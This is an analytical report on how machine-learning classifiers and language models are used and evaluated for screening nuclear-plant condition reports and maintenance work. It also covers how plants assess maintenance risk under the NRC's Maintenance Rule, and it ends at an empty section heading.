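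Some of the classifier's 30,196 "false alarms" could also be its most useful results, because they may be real problems that staff missed. If staff overlooked a problem in 1% of the reports they called harmless, about 7,200 adverse reports have the wrong label. The classifier may have flagged all of them, in which case nearly a quarter of its false alarms were real problems, or it may have learned to miss the same kinds of problem and flagged none. An engineer could recheck a sample of the false alarms to find out which is closer to the truth. Finding problems that both staff and the classifier missed is harder, and depends on how the plant samples the reports that the classifier clears.

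EPRI also collected results from unnamed utilities. One trained IBM's Watson software to predict whether a report was adverse and how severe it was. After more training and feedback, agreement with staff rose from 82.8% in the pilot to 96.9% on whether a report was adverse, and from 75.9% to 83.1% on severity. Both labels were right for 80.0% of reports, close to the 80.5% expected if the errors were independent. Errors will therefore add up quickly if a plant automates many fields. Ten independent decisions that are each 95% accurate will all be right only about 60% of the time.

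Another utility reached about 79% accuracy and decided this wasn't enough to automate anything. Neither utility's figure is much help in estimating how many adverse reports were missed unless we also know what share of its reports were adverse. EPRI says severity labels can be as unbalanced as 98% to 2%. With that split, a tool that cleared every report would be 98% accurate, higher than either utility's figure, but would miss every adverse report.

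### GPT-4 on Ontario Power Generation's reports

A language model can classify reports without labelled examples if the prompt describes the categories. de Costa, Anwar and colleagues (2024), in *Classification of Safety Events at Nuclear Sites using Large Language Models (LLMs)*, tried this with GPT-4 at Ontario Power Generation. Their study covered worker safety, meaning injuries, illness and hazards such as exposure to a harmful substance. They chose GPT-4 partly because recognising such events doesn't require knowledge of the plant. Judging whether a valve repair affects reactor coolant does, so their results don't carry over directly to screening reports for safety significance.

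The study used a random sample of 100,000 reports from a database of possible safety events. People had reviewed each report and classified 9,642 as safety events. These labels are probably better than average, since the reports had been reviewed more thoroughly than most. Sorting them was harder than sorting ordinary reports, because a search had already selected them as possibly relevant to safety.

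As a baseline, the researchers tried a nearest-neighbour classifier that compared each report with the five most similar ones from a sample of 10,000. Its overall accuracy was promising, but it missed too many safety events. They then tried a series of prompts:

| Prompt | Accuracy | Recall for safety events | Other reports correctly cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of a safety event | 29.3% | 99.2% | 21.9% |
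| Three criteria from health and safety staff | 51.1% | About 98% (see below) | About 46% |
| Same criteria, with advice on corrective actions and unlikely harm | 78.9% | 89.3% | About 78% |
| Revised criteria with a score from 0 to 100, flagging scores of 70 or more | 77.1% | 78% | 77% |

With the first prompt, GPT-4 wrongly flagged about 70,000 reports, partly because of the company's strong safety culture. Staff tend to connect almost any problem to safety because that's how work gets priority, so reports about purely technical faults often mention safety. Work orders may well have the same problem.

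In the second prompt, de Costa and colleagues asked the model whether someone was or could have been injured, whether there was a dangerous physical condition, and whether the report described a hazard or its correction. They give the recall for safety events as 46.1%, but also say the model was still biased towards flagging reports, which doesn't fit such a low recall. The 46.1% is probably the share of reports without safety events that the model cleared correctly. If so, the overall accuracy implies a recall of about 98%.

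The third prompt made the biggest difference. Under its rules, a corrective action makes a report a safety event only if it addresses a direct threat to people, and a very unlikely harm may not count. Similar rules for borderline cases also helped language models follow guidelines in the human-error study by Xiao and colleagues.

For the last two prompts, the researchers asked for a score so that they could adjust the threshold. At first, GPT-4 gave only multiples of 0.1, which left few thresholds to choose from. In the final prompt, they asked for whole numbers up to 100 that weren't always multiples of 5 or 10. They also told the model to flag any report that mentioned the Joint Health and Safety Committee, which is effectively a keyword rule that reflects how this company labels its reports.

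The paper calls the final version the best so far, but at a threshold of 70 its accuracy and recall were both lower than the third prompt's. The samples may have differed, since the researchers didn't run every prompt on the full set. The final version's advantage is that a plant can lower the threshold to catch more events. But the plant can't treat a score of 70 as a 70% probability, because nothing in the prompt ties the scores to actual frequencies.

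Accuracy is again a poor guide, since a classifier that cleared every report would have been 90.4% accurate. With the sample's mix of reports, the final version's precision would be about 27%, so nearly three of every four flags would be false alarms. The third prompt's precision would be about 30%. This level of precision might be acceptable for a tool that gives health and safety staff a shorter list to read, but not for one that makes the decision.

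The study doesn't show that a language model is the best choice for this task. The researchers argue that traditional classifiers struggle when one category is rare, but they report detailed results only for the nearest-neighbour method. They mention that XGBoost, which like CatBoost is based on decision trees, had high recall but lower overall performance. TF-IDF with ridge regression would have been a useful comparison on the same 100,000 reports, since it was the best method in the Idaho study and needs almost no computing power.

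Newer results come from related tasks. *A knowledge-informed large language model framework*, published in October 2025, uses a language model based on BERT, which is much smaller than GPT-4. The researchers trained it for the task instead of relying on a prompt. Its 95.1% accuracy on shutdown events overstates the whole system's accuracy, because the keyword filter that runs first had already dropped 12% of them. In the 2026 study by Xiao and colleagues, a much newer model with well-written rules beat a simple text classifier by only two reports out of 30.

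The latest published scores for condition reports seem to be from 2024. Language models have improved greatly since then, and a current one would probably classify the Ontario reports much more accurately than GPT-4 did. Inconsistent labels would still limit its score. If two screeners would disagree about one report in twenty, even a model that classified every report correctly would be marked wrong on some of them.

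### A hypothetical year of coolant checks

We can illustrate what these error rates would mean for safety screening by applying them to the check for effects on reactor coolant. The calculation is hypothetical because nobody has tested these tools on that check. In this example, a unit has 7,500 work orders a year, operators check half of them, and 150 of those 3,750 actually affect the coolant.

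| Error rates taken from | Caught | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best Idaho classifier for adverse conditions | 124 | 26 | About 150 |
| GPT-4 with the first Ontario prompt | 149 | 1 | About 2,800 |
| GPT-4 with the final Ontario prompt | 117 | 33 | About 830 |

With a recall of 82.7%, the Idaho classifier would find 124 of the 150 true cases. It wrongly flagged 4.2% of harmless condition reports, and at that rate it would also flag about 150 of the other 3,600 work orders. With the same error rates, its precision would fall from 81.6% to about 45%, because only 4% of these work orders are true cases, compared with 18% of the condition reports.

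A real tool could easily do worse. The Idaho classifier learned from more than 160,000 adverse reports, while one unit would collect only 1,500 positive examples in ten years, if someone recorded the operators' answers. The text is also less informative. Al Rashdan and colleagues note that work orders inherit the short text of condition reports, and software needs more context to automate the scoping decisions.

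The calculation also counts all missed cases equally. Missing the 26 might not matter much if they were borderline jobs that would barely change the coolant level, but they could be the most dangerous of the 150 if they included the earlier air dryer filter job, whose work order never mentions coolant. None of the studies breaks down its missed cases by severity.

The Idaho-style tool would save the plant only about 50 hours a year, or about $10,000. Operators now spend about 187 hours a year researching 375 suspicious work orders, and they would spend about 137 hours if they researched only the roughly 275 that the tool flagged. But every two weeks, the plant would miss a job that affects the coolant.

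## Automated condition-report screening at operating plants

US plants use software in three ways when screening condition reports. If someone reports a dripping tap in the canteen, software can classify the report as harmless and pass it on without anyone screening it, suggest that classification to the staff who screen reports, or find earlier reports about the same tap and leave the classification to the staff. Figures for the industry's use of AI often combine all three.

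Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026) quotes a report in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum that nearly all 94 US reactors had the chance to adopt AI tools in 2026, and that most did. The products it describes, from Atomic Canyon and Nuclearn, mainly help staff search documents and handle paperwork, and their language models "report to humans". Some plants also use simpler classifiers to make decisions on condition reports without a human screener. The most detailed public account of these classifiers dates from 2022, so plants may well automate more of their screening now.

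### Plants where software screens reports alone

That account is the guide that Nuclearn prepared for EPRI. It describes automation at five utilities, which it doesn't name.

"Utility G" had gone furthest. It handles about 20,000 condition reports a year, and its software has assigned all the trend codes since mid-2019. For screening, the software spent well over a year only recommending each report's significance, responsible group and corrective actions, which a committee then checked. In summer 2021 the utility let about 10% of reports bypass the committee, and later about 20%, or 4,000 a year. Those reports still go to a management review, where a person can catch mistakes, but the software has already filled in the form by then.

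EPRI puts the accuracy of the significance label on these reports at 100%, but it doesn't state how many reports anyone checked, and it found no specific quality-control method at any of the utilities. There may also be a conflict of interest. According to *Backlogs are risk*, published by Nuclearn, the company's founders worked on automation at the Palo Verde plant in Arizona before starting the company in 2021. If Utility G is Palo Verde, the founders were describing their own project.

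"Utility A" appears to be Exelon, because its data and software match those in Exelon's slides. Since late 2019 it has used software to help decide whether a report describes a functional failure under the Maintenance Rule, an NRC regulation on monitoring how well maintenance works. Alvey and colleagues show how the software routes reports according to the probability it gives for a significant problem:

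| Probability | What happens next |
|---|---|
| Below 50% | No further review |
| 50% to 80% | A system engineer assesses the effect on the equipment |
| Above 80% | A committee reviews the report |

The software's percentages are better understood as ranking scores than as true probabilities. If they were true probabilities, the software would clear a report with a 49% chance of being significant, but Exelon's low miss rates in testing suggest that few real problems score below 50%. Another plant couldn't safely use the same cut-off without testing it on its own reports.

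At "Utility D", which trained IBM's Watson software, people review the labels the software recommends. Since August 2020 the screening group has worked "by exception", which presumably means it accepts the labels unless something looks wrong. In testing, the software got both labels right 80% of the time. At that rate, about 1,800 of the utility's 9,000 reports a year would have at least one wrong label for the group to notice.

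The utility reported that the cost of screening a report fell from $112 to about $13. However, the software's annual fee of $125,000 alone is nearly $14 per report, so the $13 can't include any staff time. EPRI is also unclear about how much work the utility eliminated. It lists the group's meeting among the eliminated tasks, but also says the group still reviews recommendations.

Evidence from Canada is more limited. At Ontario Power Generation, de Costa and colleagues proposed using their language-model classifier alongside manual review. Their 2024 paper reports experiments, not routine use.

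### How a plant can introduce automatic screening

EPRI recommends five steps:

| Step | What the software does | What staff do |
|---|---|---|
| Data, decisions, direction | Nothing yet | Agree on the data, the decisions to automate and the errors they can accept |
| Assess | Classifies past reports offline | Look for problems and adjust the models |
| Recommend | Suggests answers for new reports | Screen every report and record what they change |
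| Semi-automation | Screens the reports it is most confident about | Screen the rest, plus a random sample |
| Automation | Screens as many as the plant allows | Handle uncertain reports and audit the others |

Utilities typically spent six months to two years showing that a system worked. EPRI suggests starting with trend codes, where mistakes do little harm, and leaving the safety significance of reports until later.

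Running the software alongside staff is the most useful of these steps, because it tests the software on new reports before any of them skip review. But it probably overstates the software's accuracy, because staff who see a suggested answer may accept it without much thought, and every mistake they accept counts as agreement. A plant could avoid this by hiding the suggestion until the screener has answered.

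The plant must then choose a confidence threshold. Let *p* be the probability that the software's answer is right, *V* the saving from a correct automatic decision and *C* the cost of a wrong one. Automation pays for itself when p × V is at least (1 − p) × C, so the threshold is:

p = C ÷ (V + C)

In EPRI's example, a correct decision saves $100 and a wrong one costs $2,400, which gives a confidence threshold of 96%. If the plant automates 100 reports at exactly that confidence, it saves $9,600 on the 96 correct ones and loses $9,600 on the other four.

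The threshold depends heavily on *C*. A wrong label on the canteen tap costs almost nothing, but if a wrong label on a safety pump cost $100,000, the threshold would be 99.9%. A single threshold based on an average cost is too strict for the tap and too lenient for the pump, so a plant would do better to set thresholds by type of equipment.

The formula also assumes that the software's confidence scores are accurate. Training often pushes these scores towards 0% or 100%, so some wrong answers get high confidence scores. EPRI therefore advises starting with a threshold well above the calculated one and lowering it gradually.

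Some reports should go to a person regardless of the software's confidence. EPRI's examples are significant conditions adverse to quality, reports that mention safety culture, reports written by auditors, and reports unlike anything in the training data. Most of these are easy to identify, but a plant can't reliably send significant conditions to a person if the software has to identify them first. In the Idaho tests, even the best classifier missed 78 of 112. A safer rule would use facts the plant already has, for instance by sending every report on safety-related equipment to a person.

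Simple keyword rules can help here, although EPRI considers them poor at classifying reports. In its example, a rule treats "high-pressure safety injection" as a sign of a safety problem and so flags a report about an operator who was late for training on that system. When the rule only decides who reads the report, such a mistake wastes a few minutes.

The plant has to keep checking the reports that bypass the screeners. EPRI recommends sending a random 5 to 10% of them through normal screening in the long run, without telling the screeners which reports are in the sample. The screeners' decisions also provide new training data. The software shouldn't be trained on its own past answers, because it would then assign higher confidence to its mistakes.

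A sample of that size can show whether overall accuracy is falling, but it's a weak check for rare, serious errors. If Utility G's software wrongly cleared ten adverse reports among its 4,000 automatic decisions in a year, a 5% sample would have only a 40% chance of including any of them (1 − 0.95¹⁰). The plant could improve its chances by sampling reports on important equipment more heavily.

The guide is inconsistent about how much monitoring matters. It warns that a system without monitoring has a high risk of failure, but elsewhere suggests omitting it to save money, provided the plant takes other precautions. It estimates that a full screening system costs $520,000, including $5,000 for deployment and monitoring infrastructure. No utility in the survey was monitoring its system as core business software.

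Plants also need people who can still screen reports themselves, because all of the reports go back to them if the software fails or someone presses the emergency stop that EPRI recommends. Changing the screening rules also takes longer, because someone has to retrain the classifier or send the affected reports to people.

### Nuclearn's figures

Nuclearn's screening product, CAP AI, classifies condition reports and routes them to the right staff. SJF Ventures' *Why We Invested in Nuclearn* says the company serves roughly half of the US nuclear fleet. Nuclearn claims that more than 70 facilities in North America and the UK use at least one of its products. Neither figure shows how many plants let the software screen reports without a person, because a customer could use it only for suggestions.

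SJF Ventures, which has a financial interest in Nuclearn, also claims that in one case CAP AI and the company's Maintenance Rule tool "automated 87% of over 38,000 condition reports", saved more than 5,600 hours of engineering time and maintained 99.95% accuracy.

That would be about 33,000 reports, with a saving of roughly ten minutes each. But SJF Ventures doesn't name the plant or give the confidence threshold, and "automated" could mean that the software closed the whole screening step for those reports or only that it answered the Maintenance Rule question. The narrower meaning seems more likely, because the saving is in engineering time and engineers usually do the Maintenance Rule review. SJF Ventures also describes the accuracy as that of "decision support", so people may still have made some of the decisions.

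The 99.95% accuracy is less impressive than it looks because functional failures are rare. Alvey and colleagues point out that software that never found one would have been 99.8% accurate on Exelon's data. If 0.2% of reports involve functional failures, 38,000 reports would include about 76. If the 99.95% applies to the 33,000 automated reports, about 17 of the answers were wrong. The software would have missed more than a fifth of the failures if all 17 errors were missed cases, and none if they were all false alarms. SJF Ventures doesn't say how many were missed cases.

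Nuclearn's own estimate of typical savings is lower, at roughly 1,800 hours a year. It assumes 40 condition reports a day, 15 minutes to screen each one, and automatic screening of about half. Even this is probably too high, because the software screens the easiest reports first and, as EPRI notes, the ones left for people take longer than average. Automating half of the reports therefore saves less than half of the screening time.

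Jensen Hughes, the engineering firm that worked with Exelon, sells a competing tool. The company claims in *Data Advisr™ AI-Driven Maintenance + CR Processing for Nuclear Facilities* that the tool cuts review time for condition reports by "up to 80%". That figure is a maximum, so it gives little indication of the reduction at an average plant.

### MIRACLE and a search before an NRC inspection

Idaho National Laboratory has its own screening software, MIRACLE (Machine Intelligence for Review and Analysis of Condition Logs and Entries). Krome, Al Rashdan and colleagues explain in *MIRACLE* that the software gives a confidence score for whether a report describes a condition adverse to quality. A plant could use that score to screen reports automatically, make suggestions or recheck old decisions. The laboratory licenses the software to others and claims that it performs 5% better than competing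 products, but it does not name those products or the measure it used.

In Reuters Events' *AI gains ground in nuclear industry*, Al Rashdan says that in tests against people "the machine outperformed the human every time". The article includes no numbers, and Idaho's published accuracy tests can't support the claim because they measure only agreement with staff.

Xcel Energy, a utility with two nuclear plants in Minnesota, tried a set of Idaho tools for rechecking old decisions. Every two years the NRC inspects how well a station finds and fixes its problems, and the station assesses itself beforehand. Esser (2024), in *Application of AI and Analytics for Pre-Problem Identification & Resolution Self Assessment*, reports that Xcel's self-assessment used to take about ten people a week, or 400 hours in total. For one objective, they read 20 of 3,000 to 5,000 reports, reviewed one week of operations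 logs and related records, and interviewed five people.

A random sample of 20 reports can easily miss a problem. If staff had wrongly classified 1% of the reports, the sample would have only an 18% chance of including any of the mistakes.

In February 2024 Xcel piloted a search of a station's whole set of condition reports, and the Idaho researchers carried out a parallel assessment. One of the models classified every report again, with these results:

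| | Software: adverse | Software: not adverse |
|---|---|---|
| Staff: adverse | 17% | 3% |
| Staff: not adverse | 17% (about 900 reports) | 63% |

The 900 reports in the bottom row were possible mistakes by the staff. Another model flagged about 300 reports where staff might have been wrong about whether the problem needed a work request. Xcel hadn't set aside enough people to investigate all of these during the assessment week, and Esser lists "more work" among the AI method's problems. At 15 minutes each, the 900 reports alone would take 225 hours, more than half the time the old assessment took.

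Some of the reports staff did look into deserved further investigation, and others were false alarms. Esser suggests refining how the models treat reports on degraded conditions, such as leaks, and reports that only add information about an earlier problem. The analysis also wrongly identified certain activities as missing because it didn't account for the station's rules, under which the station creates that type of activity only for adverse conditions.

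Only 38 of the 900 reports had a confidence score above 80%. Staff could read those in about ten hours, but they would learn nothing about the other 860 or so. It would be better to also read a random 100 of the rest. If five of the 100 were real mistakes, there would be about 43 among the 860, more than the high-confidence group could contain. Xcel would then know that the cut-off was too high.

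The pilot was still a good use for an imperfect classifier because staff had already screened every report, so the software could only add to what they had found. If it missed a mistake, the station was no worse off, as long as nobody took the result as proof that the remaining reports were fine.

Xcel has also developed its own machine-learning models for screening new reports, according to the Nuclear Energy Institute's *CAP Intelligent Advisor*. But in December 2024 Esser listed formally building and deploying AI models in the company's screening software as a next step. An announcement that a utility has developed a tool therefore doesn't show that its staff rely on it.

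### NIVA searches documents

In August 2026, Atomic Canyon and several industry groups launched the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) for the whole US fleet. It has the widest reach of any tool that year, but it doesn't classify condition reports. Atomic Canyon's chief executive, Trey Lauderdale, told Axios that the aim is to help workers do more, not to replace them (*The nuclear industry has a new AI tool*, 2026).

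World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* describes the two assistants NIVA started with. The Knowledge Assistant answers questions using NRC guides, industry standards and EPRI's technical reports. The Operating Experience Assistant finds past events by meaning instead of exact keywords, and the user can then ask questions about the results. The search models were a joint project with Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which helped train them on more than 53 million pages of NRC data.

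The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which US utilities set up to promote safety at their plants, sponsors this joint industry project, and EPRI manages it (Austin, 2026, *Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) Pilot Project*). The project was launched for US plants, but its oversight committee also includes Ontario Power Generation. Early users in a six-month pilot included Constellation Energy, which took over Exelon's reactors in 2022.

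In safety screening, NIVA could help most by searching operating experience. An operator checking the air dryer job from the coolant example could ask for events in which work on compressed air had closed valves in the letdown line. A search by meaning might find a report that mentions only "loss of control air". The operator would still have to judge whether the event was relevant.

It's hard to say how reliably NIVA finds such events. Austin and World Nuclear News give no accuracy figures, and Austin labels the screenshots in his slides "unverified output". A simple test would be to count how often NIVA finds events that engineers have already linked to particular jobs.

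A third assistant will suggest troubleshooting plans for degraded equipment, which is closer to a maintenance decision, and it is taking longer to develop. Austin's March 2026 schedule listed the module for the second quarter, but it was still in development at the August launch, with a pilot planned for later in the year.

### From condition reports to work orders

None of these tools determines whether a maintenance job is safe to schedule, but several deal with maintenance work. The software at Utilities A and G generates corrective actions, which can include maintenance work. EPRI notes that some systems are designed to suggest too many actions because staff find it easier to delete one than to write one, and that this can lead to more cancelled work orders. Jensen Hughes includes maintenance requests in its product, and SJF Ventures says that Nuclearn's AtomAssist helps users write work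 plans.

These functions help staff decide what work to do and how to describe it. Safety screening also requires information about the state of the plant during the week of the job. Atomic Canyon's Neutron platform, which the Diablo Canyon plant in California began installing in 2024, may be a better starting point for this screening. World Nuclear News quotes the company as saying that Neutron can connect to a station's licensing documents, procedures and maintenance history. For the redundancy check, it would also need the current schedule and equipment status.

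A plant could test a tool by following EPRI's approach and running it alongside its operators for a year or two. The operators would answer each screening question before seeing the tool's answer, and record any changes they made to the plan and why. Even if the tool proved useless, the plant would have the labelled work orders it needs to test the next one.

Bypassing the operators would be riskier than bypassing a condition-report committee. A later review can often correct a wrong label on a condition report in time, but a wrongly cleared job may disable a pump on the day it starts. Any sampling would therefore have to happen before the work starts, which is feasible because most jobs are scheduled weeks ahead. The sampled jobs would also need a second check in the final days before the work, in case another pump has failed since the first.

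## The weekly risk assessment that engineers keep

Correct answers to every screening question about every job still don't show how much risk the week's jobs add up to. Paragraph (a)(4) of the Maintenance Rule (10 CFR 50.65) requires the owner of a US plant, before the work starts, to "assess and manage the increase in risk" that maintenance may cause. The NRC's *Assessing and Managing Risk Before Maintenance Activities at Nuclear Power Plants* quotes this requirement, which covers tests as well as repairs and preventive work. The owner may limit the assessment to equipment that a risk-informed evaluation has shown to be significant.

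The NRC added the requirement for this assessment in July 1999. The NRC (1997) had reported that its inspections found a substantial number of cases in which plants removed equipment for preventive maintenance without assessing the risk, and that some of these removals significantly increased it.

The rule doesn't forbid risky maintenance. A plant may assess the risk by counting the trains left to perform each safety function, by calculating the risk, or by combining the two. In practice, US utilities use a probabilistic risk assessment, according to the EPRI tutorial *Configuration Risk Management* (Weglian, 2026).

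### How the software calculates the risk

A probabilistic risk assessment starts with events that could lead to an accident, such as a loss of power from the grid, and estimates how often the safety equipment would fail to cope. Suppose only one such event matters at an invented plant. It happens once in 500 years on average, and it damages the core only if safety trains A and B both fail. Each train fails one time in ten, independently of the other. The core-damage frequency is then:

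0.002 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 2×10⁻⁵ per year

If a crew takes train A out of service, its chance of failure becomes 1, and the frequency rises tenfold:

0.002 × 1 × 0.1 = 2×10⁻⁴ per year

Real models cover many more events and failures, but they treat an outage in much the same way and don't need machine learning to do it. Engineers link each component to a failure in a fault tree, a diagram of how small failures combine to disable a system. When the component goes out of service, a program called a risk monitor sets that failure to "true" and recalculates the risk. Weglian names Phoenix, Paragon and RiskWatcher as examples of risk monitors.

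The risk also depends on how long the work lasts. The NRC's *Maintenance Risk Assessment and Risk Management Significance Determination Process* (2026) gives this formula, where 8,760 is the number of hours in a year:

added core-damage probability = rise in core-damage frequency × hours ÷ 8,760

If train A is out for 72 hours, the result is:

(2×10⁻⁴ − 2×10⁻⁵) × 72 ÷ 8,760 ≈ 1.5×10⁻⁶

That is about one chance in 680,000. Engineers should measure the rise from a plant with everything available, because starting from a yearly average that already includes some maintenance makes the job look safer than it is.

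Risks from separate jobs don't simply add up. Suppose another crew disables train B for six of the 72 hours. During that time nothing is left to cope with the event, so the core-damage frequency is 2×10⁻³ per year. The six hours add about 1.4×10⁻⁶, as much as the other 66 hours combined, bringing the total to 2.7×10⁻⁶. If the crew does the train B job the following week, the two jobs add only 1.6×10⁻⁶. The technical specifications would normally prohibit planning this overlap, but smaller versions of the same effect occur between systems that the specifications treat separately.

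### From a number to an action

The industry guideline NUMARC 93-01 sets out what a plant should do with the result. NRC's *Regulations and Guidance* lists Revision 4F as the current version, and the NRC describes its bands as follows:

| Added core-damage probability | What the plant should do |
|---|---|
| Below 10⁻⁶ | Use normal work controls |
| 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | Take risk management actions |
| Above 10⁻⁵ | Not enter this condition voluntarily |

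At 1.5×10⁻⁶, the 72-hour job is in the middle band. Risk management actions include briefing the operators, keeping other crews away from train B, and installing backup equipment. The plant could also have the crew work around the clock, and if they finished in 48 hours, the job would add just under 10⁻⁶ and fall into the lowest band. Site procedures either prohibit work in the highest band or allow it only under tight restrictions, typically including the plant manager's written permission.

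A short job can look harmless by this measure even if it leaves the plant with no protection. With both trains out for four hours, the added probability is only 9×10⁻⁷. The guideline therefore also advises plants to think carefully before entering any condition with a core-damage frequency above 10⁻³ per year, even for a short time.

Thresholds vary between plants. Some compare the current core-damage frequency with the normal one, and Weglian gives typical limits of 2 times normal for yellow, 10 times for orange and 20 times for red. The job in our example is right at the orange limit. Other plants use the added probability of core damage, with yellow above 10⁻⁶, orange above 5×10⁻⁶ and red above 10⁻⁵, which makes the same job yellow. The first method rates the same added risk more severely at safer plants. At a plant whose normal frequency is half as high, the same rise in frequency would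 give a ratio of 19, almost red. Most US utilities are moving to the second method.

At some plants the calculation also sets the time limit. With the NRC's approval, these plants can keep equipment out of service beyond the usual limit until the added probability reaches 10⁻⁵, up to a maximum of 30 days. Train A could then be out for about 20 days. But if the engineers had left a dependency out of the model, and the calculated rise was 3×10⁻⁵ per year instead of 1.8×10⁻⁴, the calculated limit would be about 120 days. The 30-day maximum would shorten the outage, but the true added probability would still reach 1.5×10⁻⁵, well into the highest band.

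### What engineers add to the model

A job can raise the risk without taking any safety equipment out of service. The fuel truck at Vogtle was this sort of hazard. Suppose a loss of grid power is the only event that matters at our invented plant, and work in the switchyard makes it ten times as likely while the work lasts. With both trains available, the core-damage frequency rises to 2×10⁻⁴ per year, the same as with train A out and no switchyard work. If train A is also out, it rises to 2×10⁻³ per year.

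A risk monitor can calculate the effect in a moment, but someone first has to notice that the switchyard job matters and choose the factor of ten. Event reports could help them choose it, although they're a poor guide to how often similar jobs went well.

If pump A breaks down unexpectedly, pump B might have the same defect. Suppose an engineer thinks this possibility raises train B's chance of failure from 10% to 50%. With train A out, the core-damage frequency is then 10⁻³ per year instead of 2×10⁻⁴, and the 72-hour repair adds 8×10⁻⁶ to the probability of core damage instead of 1.5×10⁻⁶. For plants that use calculated time limits, the NRC's *Maintenance Risk Assessments and Emergent Work Control* (2026) requires the plant to include the higher risk in the calculation or take extra precautions, unless it can be highly confident that pump B doesn't share the fault. A language model could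 search old condition reports for the same fault on pump B, but finding nothing wouldn't rule it out.

Some effects of maintenance depend on where and how the crew works. The NRC asks its inspectors to walk through the plant and check that work hasn't opened a fire or flood barrier or blocked a sprinkler. A work order for scaffolding is unlikely to list the sprinkler head that the scaffolding will cover.

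Al Rashdan and colleagues also include separate checks for weather and the state of the grid. The answer to each is "yes" for about 1% of all work orders. They propose automating these checks with past work packages, procedures, electrical diagrams and similar records. Neither proposal uses a forecast, so the software might identify a job that would be risky in a hard frost, but not whether a frost is expected that week.

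The scope of the assessment has also grown. According to Gao, Anderson and Julka, US plants added fire risk to their programmes on 1 December 2013, more than 14 years after the NRC created the duty. A tool trained on assessments from before that date would have learned from examples that often left out fire risk.

### How assessments go wrong

The NRC lists seven ways a plant can underestimate the risk. The simplest are not doing an assessment and not updating it when the work or the plant's condition changes. A plant may also leave out some of the affected equipment or ignore jobs that have often caused transients. The method can also be wrong if the plant uses the software beyond its limits, wrongly excludes equipment from the assessment's scope, or relies on a flawed tool.

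Conventional software can catch some of these. A program can compare the current equipment status with the last assessment and warn engineers if they differ. It can also list every unassessed job on modelled equipment. Omitted equipment is harder to catch, particularly if an earlier screening check wrongly returned "no" and the job never reached the risk model.

A risk model can also become outdated when the plant changes. The NRC identified a gap in its own oversight because, after it approved a plant's use of the model for certain decisions, no later inspection checked that the model still matched the plant. Its staff visited eight sites to see how they kept their models current, and the 2026 procedure includes guidance for inspectors. Inspectors look at, among other things, whether the people who maintain the model hear about plant modifications through a formal sign-off or only informally.

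This looks like a good job for a language model. It could read each modification package, pick out changes to equipment or power supplies that the risk model covers, and send them to the engineer who maintains that model. The normal sign-off should stay in place in case the tool misses a change.

The NRC treats a poor assessment more seriously the more risk it underestimated. If a plant never assessed our 72-hour job and took no precautions, the whole 1.5×10⁻⁶ would count as underestimated risk, and the NRC would issue a "white" finding, the second lowest of four grades (green, white, yellow and red). If the plant had still effectively taken one or two kinds of risk management action, the finding would be green.

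For a 36-hour job, the same omission would probably count as minor and not become a finding, because the correct figure would have been about 7×10⁻⁷ and the plant would still have used normal work controls. This is a sensible way to direct the NRC's effort, but it means that the number of findings understates how often assessments go wrong. Inspectors also see only a sample, typically 10 to 20 cases a year at a site with one reactor. To find out whether software makes fewer mistakes than engineers, other engineers would need to redo a set of past assessments from the original records.

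### What the Idaho study left to people

In the Idaho study, Al Rashdan and colleagues propose automating nearly all of scoping, but they would still have people do two steps that concern risk, labeled B-29 and B-31.

In risk screening (B-29), engineers enter the equipment's condition in the risk model and check whether the risk changes. For about 75 work orders a year, they then spend four hours per order considering compensatory actions, which are precautions that reduce the added risk. That costs $60,000 a year at the study's rates. The study excludes the time needed to update the model, so the real cost is higher.

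The study assigns step B-31, which covers the execution week as a whole, to the cycle planner, although this section's title refers to engineers. The planner adds up the risk of all the scheduled work and compares it with past work orders and operating experience. The planner also looks for any loss of safety, radiological or environmental margin that the earlier steps didn't cover, and develops ways to reduce the risk. At 15 minutes for each online work order, this takes about 18 hours a week and costs $187,500 a year, roughly as much as the coolant, redundancy, transient and surveillance checks combined.

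Together the two steps account for about two-thirds of the scoping cost left after the study's expected savings. The study gives only a brief reason for each. According to a note on B-29, AI could help to optimise risk, but this is outside the scope of the work. For B-31, the only explanation is that the process is "too risky and complicated to automate".

That verdict carries some weight, because the study credits automation generously elsewhere and gives B-31 none at all. But the step contains several different tasks, and software already does some of them:

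| Task | Who or what does it now |
|---|---|
| Decide which equipment a job will disable, and for how long | Operators and engineers |
| Calculate the core-damage frequency for each combination of outages | Risk monitor |
| Add up the risk and assign a colour | Risk monitor |
| Rank equipment by how much its return would reduce the risk | Risk monitor |
| Decide whether a job makes an accident more likely, and by how much | Engineers |
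| Look for combined effects outside the model | Cycle planner |
| Choose and approve precautions | Engineers and managers |

An average week has about 72 online jobs, so the set of equipment out of service can change at most 144 times as jobs start and finish. A risk monitor can work through all of these combinations and do it again when a job overruns, which no planner could do by hand. Complexity is therefore a weak reason for leaving the calculations to people.

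Engineers are still needed to search for effects outside the risk model, because the information needed to find them may not be in any database. Suppose two jobs on unrelated systems each depend on an operator closing a valve by hand if something goes wrong. Each plan works on its own, but both rely on the same operator, and the valves are at opposite ends of the plant. Nobody may have recorded this conflict. There is also no reliable set of past answers to train a classifier on, because engineers rarely find out whether a week without incident was safe or just lucky.

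A language model could still read all 72 work orders and suggest possible conflicts to the planner. Part of B-31 is comparing the week with past work orders, and the study considers comparison methods ready for use. The objection that the step is "too risky" applies much less to a tool that only adds to the planner's list than to one that replaces the planner, provided the planner finishes the search before seeing the suggestions.

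### Why a lower number isn't always safer

Using AI to optimise risk, as proposed in the study, is harder than it sounds. Planners already try to separate jobs that produce a high risk in combination, and a program could search thousands of possible schedules for the one with the lowest total risk. But it would minimise the calculated risk, which is not quite the same as the actual risk.

Weglian notes that some plants reset their running total of added risk every week. A program set to keep each week below 10⁻⁶ could schedule our 72-hour job to start 36 hours before the reset. Each week's total would then be about 7×10⁻⁷, in the lowest band, although the job would be just as risky. A program that counted only online risk could also move work into an outage, where it might be more dangerous.

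Precautions pose the opposite problem, because many reduce the real risk without changing the calculated risk. Briefing the operators before a job probably makes a mistake less likely, but the model may have no way to show by how much, in which case the program would count the briefing as extra work with no benefit.

Engineers can deal with part of this by giving the program stricter rules, such as counting each job's risk from start to finish and including the risk during outages. They would still need to read the proposed schedule and check where the risk had moved.

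### The availability check that software could do

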